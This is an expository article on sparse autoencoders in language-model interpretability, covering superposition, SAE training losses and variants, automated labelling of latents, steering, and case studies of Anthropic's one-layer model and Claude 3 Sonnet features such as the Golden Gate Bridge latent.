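# Sparse autoencoders: recovering readable features from transformer activations, and what else they have been used for

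## Why neurons are hard to read and how a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. Its input is a list of numbers from one point in the larger model's computation. It converts this list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original from the longer list. Researchers hope that each entry in the longer list stands for one thing a person could name, such as legal language or the letter W. They have disagreed about how often this happens, and how useful the entries are when it does, since they began applying SAEs to language models in earnest in 2023.

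Sparse autoencoders belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a model computes its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces their mathematics to sparse coding. In the 1990s, neuroscientists used sparse coding to break each natural image into a few basic patterns, and found that the patterns matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well.

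### Activations, neurons and superposition

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and turns every token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token on its own. Both add their output to the vector rather than replacing it, so the vector after any layer is the starting vector plus everything added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still often study, each activation in the residual stream has 768 numbers.

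In large language models, few neurons (the individual numbers in an activation) seem to respond to only one thing, such as French text or sarcasm. If they all did, we could read a model by listing what each neuron responds to. Some neurons do behave like this, particularly in image classifiers. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single language model neuron that becomes active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic.

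There is even less reason to expect each coordinate of the residual stream to have a single meaning. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and get a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates. There is more reason to expect single meanings inside an MLP, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, but polysemantic neurons occur there too.

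Elhage and colleagues explain this with the superposition hypothesis: a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and the hypothesis assumes that each feature is a direction in activation space. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but if they need only be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with d. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature also produces a small signal along the others, which is called interference. When most features are absent most of the time, few interfere at once, and a nonlinear function can filter out the remaining noise.

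To test whether networks do this, Elhage and colleagues trained very small ones to compress five invented features, of varying importance, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity (each feature absent four times in five), it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. This shows superposition in a toy network, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise without it.

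### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a large stock, then reading it means finding the stock and working out which members are in use. An SAE attempts both with two matrix multiplications. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

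Each entry of z is a latent. Row i of W_enc is a template for latent i. The encoder measures how well x matches each template, adds the bias b_enc, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W_dec is the latent's direction, d_i. The decoder multiplies each direction by the strength of its latent, adds up the results, and adds a fixed offset b_dec. A latent is part of the SAE, while a feature is something in the model under study, so whether a particular latent matches a feature has to be tested. Many papers use the word "feature" for both.

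To train the SAE, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, collect its activations and adjust the SAE's weights to lower a loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Training requires no labels and leaves the language model unchanged. The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, which keeps the code faithful to the activation. This term alone would be useless, because a code with more entries than the activation can simply copy it in some arbitrary arrangement. The second term penalizes active latents using the L1 norm, which is the sum of the code's entries when none are negative. The number λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Raising λ gives more zeros but a worse reconstruction, and if λ is too low, the code has too many active latents to read.

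Ideally, the penalty would be on the number of active latents, called L0. But a small change to a weight almost always leaves this count unchanged, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The L1 norm is a substitute that does have a slope. However, halving every entry of the code and doubling every decoder column halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction or switching off any latents. Training procedures commonly prevent this by fixing each decoder column's length at one.

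The code is wider than the activation because of superposition. If the model stores more features than it has dimensions, a code with only d latents would have to put several features on each latent, making the latents as polysemantic as the neurons. Researchers choose how much wider to make the code. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the OpenAI researchers Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained SAEs with very different widths for GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, including one with 2,048 latents and one with 131,072. Their largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

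### A worked example in the plane

Take a model with two dimensions and three features, whose directions have length one and point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use these three arrows to store red, green and blue in a plane. The dot product of any two arrows is −1/2. Suppose that training has already found the right directions, so that the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec are d₁, d₂ and d₃, and that all biases are zero. The SAE then treats four inputs as follows.

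| Features present | Activation x | W_enc x | Code z | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·d₂ | (−1, 1.73) | (−1, 2, −1) | (0, 2, 0) | 0 |
| d₁ + d₂ | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.25 |
| 2·d₁ + d₂ | (1.5, 0.87) | (1.5, 0, −1.5) | (1.5, 0, 0) | 0.75 |
| d₁ + d₂ + d₃ | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the autoencoder reconstructs the input exactly. The input's overlap with each of the other two directions is −1, ReLU sets both values to zero, and the decoder returns 2·d₂.

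The activations also show why a single coordinate looks polysemantic. The first coordinate is 1 for d₁ and −1/2 for both d₂ and d₃, so it changes with all three features. It has the same value for 2·d₂ and 2·d₃, but the latents separate them.

Reconstruction suffers even when only two features are active. When d₁ and d₂ are equally strong, the overlap halves both readings, so the right latents come on at half strength. When d₁ is twice as strong as d₂, the second latent receives 1 from its own feature and loses 1 to the overlap, so it stays at zero. The reconstruction is then (1.5, 0), which misses the (0, 0.87) part of the input, a squared error of 0.75 out of a squared length of 3. Raising the second latent's bias would bring it back, but the latent would then also come on when only a weak d₁ is present. The exact code (2, 1, 0) has a loss of 3λ and the lossy code (1.5, 0, 0) has a loss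 of 0.75 + 1.5λ, so the lossy code has the lower loss whenever λ is above 0.5.

The activation still contains the missing information if at most two of the three features are present. Ivanitskiy and colleagues observe that each point in the plane then corresponds to exactly one combination of positive strengths, so a slower method that searched for the best code for each activation separately could find it. Older dictionary methods searched this way, but Barez and colleagues note that the search does not scale to modern language models. The encoder approximates the search in a single pass, which takes less computation. No method can recover the combination when all three features are present, because d₁ + d₂ + d₃ is zero and adding the same amount of each leaves the activation unchanged. In the colour version, a dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point. The last row of the table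 shows the extreme case, in which all three features are present, the encoder detects none of them, and the squared error is zero.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study how many features can be active at once in a simplified setting, where each feature is either on or off and an encoder of this form, given a suitable bias, only has to identify which ones are on. For 50 features spread as evenly as possible in 25 dimensions, their formula guarantees a correct answer for any three active features, and particular sets of six can also work. The number guaranteed for every possible combination grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. If features switch on at random and occasional failure is tolerable, the number can be much larger, up to the order of d/log n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of features. Either way, it is a small fraction of the features the space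 stores, so the method depends on sparsity in the model as well as in the code.

### Measuring the fit

Researchers usually report two numbers for an SAE. L0 is the number of latents active on a token, averaged over many tokens. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error from always predicting the average activation.

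An SAE can score well on both reconstruction and sparsity without its latents meaning anything. Gao and colleagues give the limiting case of an SAE with unlimited width and one active latent per token. It could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by keeping a separate direction for each one, but it would reveal no structure.

A more demanding check is to replace the real activation in the language model with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. The result depends heavily on the comparison. Relative to a model whose activations have all been set to zero, GPT-4 kept 98.2 percent of its performance with the 16-million-latent SAE inserted, but that baseline is so bad that almost any reconstruction would score well against it. Gao and colleagues preferred to compare it with models trained using less compute. By that measure, GPT-4 with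 the SAE inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

Large SAEs also waste capacity on dead latents, which stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 percent of latents die without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7 percent in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

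### What the L1 penalty gets wrong

The L1 term is meant to turn latents off, but it also weakens the ones that stay on. In the plane, take the input 2·d₂ and let the code be (0, c, 0). The loss is (2 − c)² + λc, which is lowest at c = 2 − λ/2. With λ at 0.4, the latent's strength is 1.8 instead of the true 2. This effect is called shrinkage. Gao and colleagues measured it in real SAEs by fixing which latents were active on each token and searching for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, those strengths were higher on average than the SAE's original ones.

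Their alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest values for each token, often 32, and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is the squared error alone. Nothing pushes the surviving values down, and the same test found no upward correction. Researchers also no longer have to search for a λ that gives the sparsity they want. However, every token must use exactly k latents, regardless of how much there is to represent, which Gao and colleagues considered a likely weakness.

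*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces BatchTopK, which avoids shrinkage in the same way but applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch rather than to each token. In a batch of 4,096 tokens with k set to 32, the encoder keeps the 131,072 largest values, however they are distributed among the tokens. Some tokens ended up with one active latent and others with more than 80. The token that marks the start of a text, which carries little information, had among the fewest. After training, the encoder uses a fixed threshold estimated from training data, so that a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in its batch. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma 2 2B.

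JumpReLU SAEs address a related problem with ordinary ReLU, which can't remove weak false activations without also shrinking true ones. Suppose a latent's value before ReLU is about 2 when its feature is present and about 0.3 when it is absent. ReLU lets the 0.3 through. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes it but also reduces the 2 to 1.7. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) gave each latent its own threshold, below which the output is zero and above which the value passes unchanged. A threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.3 and leaves the 2 as it is. They also replaced the L1 penalty with a penalty on L0 itself. Because L0 has no useful slope for training, they used the values close to each threshold to estimate how the average loss would change if the threshold moved. On Gemma 2 9B, the reconstructions were at least as good as those of TopK SAEs at the same sparsity.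 On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU, but JumpReLU did less harm to the model's predictions except at the sparsest setting.

Matryoshka SAEs address two faults that come from training for sparsity, whether with an L1 penalty or a TopK rule. The first is feature splitting, in which specific latents replace a general one. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so an SAE with spare latents can use one active latent per comma instead of two by folding "punctuation" into a comma latent. If it does the same for full stops and question marks, no general punctuation latent is left. The second is feature absorption, in which the general latent survives but fails to fire on some of its cases. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) arranges the latents in nested groups, like Russian dolls, and trains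 each group to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. The loss adds up the squared errors of all the groups. The smallest group has few latents to cover everything, so it does best with general ones, leaving the specific ones to the larger groups. This made splitting and absorption less common but overall reconstruction slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a later attempt to refine the method, cites similar gains on SAEBench, a public set of SAE tests, but considers the faults only partly fixed.

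### Naming a latent

A trained SAE has thousands or millions of unlabeled latents, each with a template and a direction, and someone has to work out what each one responds to. The usual first step is to collect the passages that activate a latent most strongly and look for what they have in common.

At scale, a language model interprets the latents. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. GPT-4 first describes a latent from samples of text on which it fires. In a separate prompt, a language model uses only that description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on other samples. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Scores varied widely among the first five latents from one layer of Pythia-70M, a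 small open model. The description "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, one based on the number 5 scored 0.57, one about parts of people's names scored 0.33, and one about legal terms scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than chance.

On average, latents in early layers scored well above individual neurons, random directions and directions found by older statistical methods. This lead shrank in deeper layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. SAEs may work less well there, or deeper latents may be harder to describe from input text alone, since some make more sense in terms of their effect on the output. Cunningham and colleagues measured this kind of effect for a latent that fired almost only on apostrophes. When they removed its contribution from the activation, the prediction of the letter "s" weakened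 most, as one would expect after "let'".

A description can score well and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues cite a neuron from the earlier OpenAI work that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well because it covered every case in which the neuron fired, and the score gave too little weight to the many other uses of "stop" where the neuron did not fire. The problem gets worse in large SAEs, where latents are more specific. A label from automated interpretation is therefore best treated as a guess, backed by some evidence, about what a latent responds to.

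### Steering, and the difference from a linear probe

Since every latent has a direction, one can also push the model along it. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model is generating text:

x′ = x + α·d

A positive α strengthens whatever the direction represents, and a negative α weakens it. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an interactive explainer from Google, describes a variant in which you encode the activation, raise the latent for cats, decode, and put the result back into the model. Raising a latent by α changes the reconstruction by exactly α·d, but the variant also replaces the original activation with its reconstruction. This discards whatever the SAE failed to capture, which adding α·d directly to x would preserve.

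Superposition makes steering less precise than the formula suggests. In the plane example, adding 2·d₃ to the activation 2·d₁ + d₂ raises the third latent to 0.5 but also lowers the first from 1.5 to 0.5. With hundreds or thousands of dimensions, the overlaps between directions are smaller, but there are many more of them.

Cunningham and colleagues made edits of this kind to test whether latents play a part in the model's computation. They used sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, where the natural next word is "Bob". They then changed selected latents to the values those latents took in a version with Vanessa in Bob's place, and measured how closely the model's predictions came to match its predictions for that version. Reaching a given match required changing fewer latents than principal components, which are the directions along which the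 activations vary most. For this task, at least, the SAE divided the activation into parts closer to those the model used than the principal components were.

A linear probe also yields a direction in activation space. The researcher chooses a concept, collects texts with and without it, and uses these labels to fit a simple classifier to the texts' activations, typically one that turns w·x + b into a probability. The direction is w. An SAE is trained without labels to reconstruct activations in general, and researchers name its directions afterwards. It can therefore find something nobody thought to look for, which a probe cannot do. For a concept already chosen, Barez and colleagues regard probes as the more direct instrument, because a probe can use every dimension of the activation to make one distinction, whereas an SAE latent is trained to help reconstruct the activation and may match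 the concept only roughly.

To measure how closely latents match concepts, Gao and colleagues took 61 yes-or-no classification tasks and, for each, found the single latent that best predicted the answer. These latents did substantially better than the best single coordinates of the residual stream, and the results improved with larger SAEs. The test assumes, as they acknowledge, that the model would naturally represent the 61 concepts. Neither a successful probe nor a well-matched latent shows that the model uses the information. Testing that requires changing the activation and seeing how the output responds.

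## The first detailed test on a one-layer language model

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), a study of the visual cortex, Olshausen and Field used the same kind of two-part loss that trains a sparse autoencoder. They trained on small patches of nature photographs, and one of the sparsity penalties they tried was the L1 norm. When they tested the method on artificial images built from known parts, it recovered the parts. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), studied codes with more entries than the input has dimensions, which is the kind of code needed when features are in superposition.

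*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture, brought the idea to transformers. They first made artificial activations, each the sum of a few directions from a random set with twice as many directions as dimensions. An SAE trained on these sums had decoder columns close to the true directions, as long as the L1 weight was within a range spanning almost a factor of ten. They had thought the SAE might well reconstruct the sums using the wrong directions. SAEs with up to eight times as many latents as true features still recovered nearly all the features.

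The same method gave less clear results on a small six-layer transformer. SAEs of different sizes often learned quite different directions, and there was no list of true features to check them against. Sharkey later called the language model results "underwhelming" and suspected that too little training was the cause.

Two groups published fuller studies in the autumn of 2023. Sharkey supervised the first, by Cunningham and colleagues, who trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their latents scored well, but the reconstructions lost a good deal of information. Replacing the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.) They had mixed success with MLP activations, where many latents died. In an SAE with twice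 as many latents as the MLP had neurons, fewer than half of the latents might fire often enough to be scored.

### A model with 512 neurons

The second group, at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied the MLP. In *Towards Monosemanticity* ("monosemantic" is the opposite of "polysemantic"), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. The model had an attention block followed by an MLP with 512 neurons. One of Cunningham's co-authors estimated in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) that it had only about 200,000 parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. By the same count, Pythia-70M has 19 million.

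Although the model was tiny, Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on its MLP activations from 8 billion tokens, while Cunningham and colleagues had used at most 50 million. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and Bricken and colleagues mostly analyzed one with 4,096. During training, they periodically reset latents that had stopped firing and pointed them at activations the SAE was reconstructing badly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 latents ended up dead, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The ratings described below exclude both groups.

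They had also tried to train a transformer without superposition, so that its activations wouldn't need to be decomposed afterwards. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons stayed polysemantic. To explain this, they considered a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, because it gives the lower loss.

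A single layer has one large convenience. Only a nearly linear step separates the MLP from the output, so the effect of a latent can be calculated from the weights. For a latent with direction d, the product

d · W_down · W_unembed

gives the amount that each unit of the latent adds to the score of every token in the vocabulary, apart from a normalization step that Bricken and colleagues approximated. W_down is the matrix that carries MLP activations into the residual stream, and W_unembed converts the residual stream into scores, which the model then turns into probabilities for the next token.

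### The latent for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues began with latents whose apparent meaning a simple program could check. Latent 3450 seemed to respond to Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use. The script has its own blocks in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, so they could score any token by how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole.

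Arabic script made up 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent fired, about 600 times its 0.13 percent share of the training tokens. The proportion rose with activation strength, from 25 percent when the latent was barely active to 98 percent when its value was above 5. Weak activations are therefore much less reliable signs of Arabic script, although they also have less effect on the output.

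Latent 3450 was less reliable at detecting all the Arabic text. In a random sample, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different Arabic latent fired in those places. This looks like an early case of what Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) later named feature absorption. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and latent 3450 typically fired only on the second. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent and the Arabic score was 0.74.

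The effect on the output is better evidence that the model uses the direction, since the SAE was trained without information about the output. Judging by the weights, the latent barely changed most tokens' scores but raised those of a small, separate group of Arabic characters and pieces of them. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the latent's contribution from the activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens and slightly better at predicting a full stop, which other scripts share. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value. The model then wrote Arabic script instead of continuing to count.

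The SAE might have just rediscovered an Arabic neuron, so the researchers looked for one. They checked the 20 passages that most strongly activated each of the 512 neurons, and only one passage in total was in Arabic script. The latent's direction drew on many neurons, 27 of them with a weight of at least 0.1. The neuron whose activity was most similar to the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. Someone examining the neurons one at a time would have missed the Arabic direction.

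Bricken and colleagues then trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, trained an SAE on its activations, and looked for the latent most like this one. They ran the same tests on latents for Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

| Latent | Correlation with the program's score | Correlation with the closest latent in the second model |
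|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The figure for base64 is low mostly because the program also counted hexadecimal strings, which had their own latent. Across all the latents analysed, the median correlation with the closest match in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is an easy test, since two models with the same design trained on the same text should have much in common, but neurons still did clearly worse on it.

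Some latents trigger one another through the text the model generates. In names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one latent fires on the capitals and makes an underscore more likely, and another fires on the underscore and makes capitals more likely.

### Ratings of latents and neurons

Bricken and colleagues acknowledged picking these four latents because they were easy to test. To judge the typical latent, one of them, Adam Jermyn, rated a random selection of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if you see only the passages that activate them most strongly, so he rated passages from intervals across the whole range of activation strengths. He scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons on a 14-point scale. The scale covered his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the passages and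 the tokens that the latent or neuron made more likely.

The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form even a hypothesis about it, while the median interval for latents scored 12. A gap that wide is unlikely to be noise, but it depends on the judgment of one rater, who was also an author.

Automated interpretation covered a larger sample. Claude 2 described each latent or neuron from up to 49 examples, then used the description to predict its activations on 60 new passages of nine tokens each. The predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons. In a second test, Claude picked the tokens that a latent or neuron would make more likely from a list in which half were among the most strongly raised tokens and half were random. It was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

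A control experiment complicates the first of these results. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the scrambled model. The resulting latents had a higher median score for predicted activity than those from the real model. Many of them fired on one particular token, such as "span" or "file", which made them trivial to describe. Human ratings were higher for the real model, and scores on the output-token test fell to chance for the scrambled one. A good activity score alone is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later examined this problem across model sizes.

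The latents also left part of the MLP unexplained. When the reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model kept 79 percent of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides over a model with its MLP switched off. With the SAE of 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5 percent. Bricken and colleagues thought such percentages were overestimates, because they had reached similarly high ones by training a transformer with a small MLP from scratch.

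### Feature splitting

The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" for this pattern.

The three base64 latents puzzled the researchers at first. One fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. Both made further base64 text more likely, but the digit latent favoured another digit much less. The tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit is unlikely to follow a single-digit token. The third latent seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It fired on strings that decode to ordinary text. Its strongest examples contained such strings, unlike those of the other two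 latents. Researchers would be unlikely to think of training a probe for this distinction.

In less tidy cases, latents from a smaller SAE both split and merged to form those of a larger one. One SAE had more than a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts. The one for mathematical prose made the model more likely to predict words such as "denominator" and "remainder", and a narrower one for machine learning did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". Cunningham and colleagues had similarly found separate latents for the apostrophes in "don't" and "they'll".

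Two things could explain the hundred versions of "the". The L1 penalty can lead the SAE to fuse "the" with "physics", just as it can fuse "punctuation" with "comma", even if the model stores them separately. Or the model itself may combine them, because a dedicated direction can favour exactly the nouns that follow "the" in a physics text. Separate directions could only add a push towards words that follow "the" to a push towards words common in physics. Bricken and colleagues expected the second explanation to be true to some extent.

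They also conjectured that there is an ideal set of features which an SAE of unlimited size would find, and that smaller SAEs find a coarser version of it. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a summary for general readers, therefore describes the number of latents as a "knob" for changing how fine-grained the features are. If the conjecture is right, choosing the wrong number does little harm. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) later disputed the conjecture, treating feature splitting as evidence against any such set.

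### What a one-layer model could not settle

Conjecture could compare its SAE's directions with the ones that had generated the artificial data, but the true directions aren't known for a language model, even one this small. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric of whether an SAE had worked and found none satisfactory, so they relied on several imperfect signs, including their own impression of the latents. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) points out that researchers also use "monosemantic" in several senses, including for a unit that fires on a coherent set of inputs, one that plays a single causal role, and one that cannot be divided further. The base64 latent in the smallest SAE fires on a coherent set of inputs but can be divided further.

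Using a one-layer model also limits the findings. Each latent acts almost directly on the next-token prediction, which made its effects easy to calculate and check. In a deeper model, later layers can transform a direction or make no use of it before it reaches the output. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their results might therefore carry over less well to larger models, but were somewhat reassured by the interpretable latents that Cunningham and colleagues had found in models with several layers.

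Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the experiment on an open-source one-layer model. In a comment published alongside Bricken and colleagues, he wrote that the core results seemed to hold and that a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable. But more than half of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these had almost the same encoder template, and he could not work out what it detected.

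Cost was the other open question. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters for an MLP with 10,000 neurons, and thought that training one might cost more than training the model it was meant to explain. Anthropic nevertheless described the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science". In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported SAEs with up to 34 million latents, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

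## Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues studied the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic's customers were using at the time, after its training as a chat assistant. They trained SAEs on a single layer halfway through the model, where they expected to find its more abstract features. They chose the residual stream over the MLP partly because it has fewer dimensions, so training takes less compute. If a model builds one feature in pieces across several layers, those pieces add up in the residual stream, so an SAE there is also more likely to find the whole feature than an SAE on any one MLP, although it still misses whatever later layers add.

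The three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

Over a sample of 10 million tokens, 2 percent of the latents in the smallest SAE never fired, compared with 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest. The largest therefore had about 12 million working latents, only about four times as many as the middle SAE, despite being eight times as wide. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 was about half as wide as Anthropic's largest but had more working latents, because far fewer of its latents were inactive.

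### Choosing the training settings

At this scale, trying many settings at full size would have taken too much compute. The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so the same amount can train a wide SAE briefly or a narrower one for longer. Templeton and colleagues tried many combinations at smaller amounts of compute and noted which gave the lowest loss for each. The lowest loss fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute multiplied it by about the same fraction. The best number of latents and the best number of steps also followed power laws, with latents growing somewhat faster. Templeton and colleagues used these trends, known as scaling laws, to choose the number of steps for the largest SAE, and extrapolated a similar trend to set its learning rate.

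Scaling laws can be used to get a low loss, but the aim is interpretable latents. Templeton and colleagues said that, in their experience, SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that this loss was the best thing to optimize. Gao and colleagues fitted similar laws for GPT-4 and were warier of comparing reconstruction errors between SAEs of different widths, because wider SAEs can reach a low error more easily. They also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving. For GPT-4, the amount of text this took grew as the number of latents to the power of 0.65, so doubling the latents required about 57 percent more text. Larger language models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error with the same number of active latents.

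### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best-known latent in the largest SAE responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Bricken and colleagues could check their Arabic latent against Unicode, but no simple program can decide whether a passage is about a bridge. Templeton and colleagues therefore had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade about 1,000 of the latent's activations from 0 (text unrelated to the latent's description) to 3 (text the description fits cleanly). Essentially all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge. Some weaker ones were on text about other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. Sonnet may use weak activations to represent related or uncertain ideas, or the SAE may have failed to separate neighbouring features.

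These grades measure specificity, which is whether the bridge is present when the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether the latent fires whenever the bridge is present, since that requires an unbiased collection of texts about the bridge. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. This latent had a higher average activation than any other in every language they tried. It also fired on images of the bridge, even though the SAE was trained only on text.

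The researchers tested how the Golden Gate Bridge latent affects the output by clamping it, which means holding it at a chosen value whatever the input. When they clamped it at ten times its highest observed value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version steered this way, called Golden Gate Claude. Clamping a latent for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. The researchers had named both latents only from the inputs that activated them, so clamping was a separate test of the names.

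### Errors in code

The researchers also looked for latents that represent concepts more abstract than a bridge. One latent in the smallest SAE fired on a Python function that misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". To test whether it was specific to Python errors or to typing mistakes, they varied the example. The latent fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid input to a function. They concluded that it responds to a broad variety of errors in code, and suspected that many other latents respond to errors too.

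Clamping the latent to three times its maximum made Claude continue a correct program with an invented error message. Clamping it to minus five times the maximum made Claude continue a faulty program with the output that the program would have produced without the bug. When the researchers also added a Python prompt for a new line of code, Claude rewrote the function correctly, though they noted that this result was sensitive to the details of the prompt.

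Another latent fired on functions that perform addition, including those that add only by calling another function. Clamping it to five times its maximum activation made Claude output 3 for a function that multiplied 1 by 2, and describe the function as adding its inputs.

The researchers picked these latents because they were interesting, so they also ran automated interpretation on 100 random latents and 100 random neurons. As in the one-layer model, the latents scored significantly better. The latents also weren't just copies of neurons. For 82 percent of a random sample of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated with the latent above 0.3.

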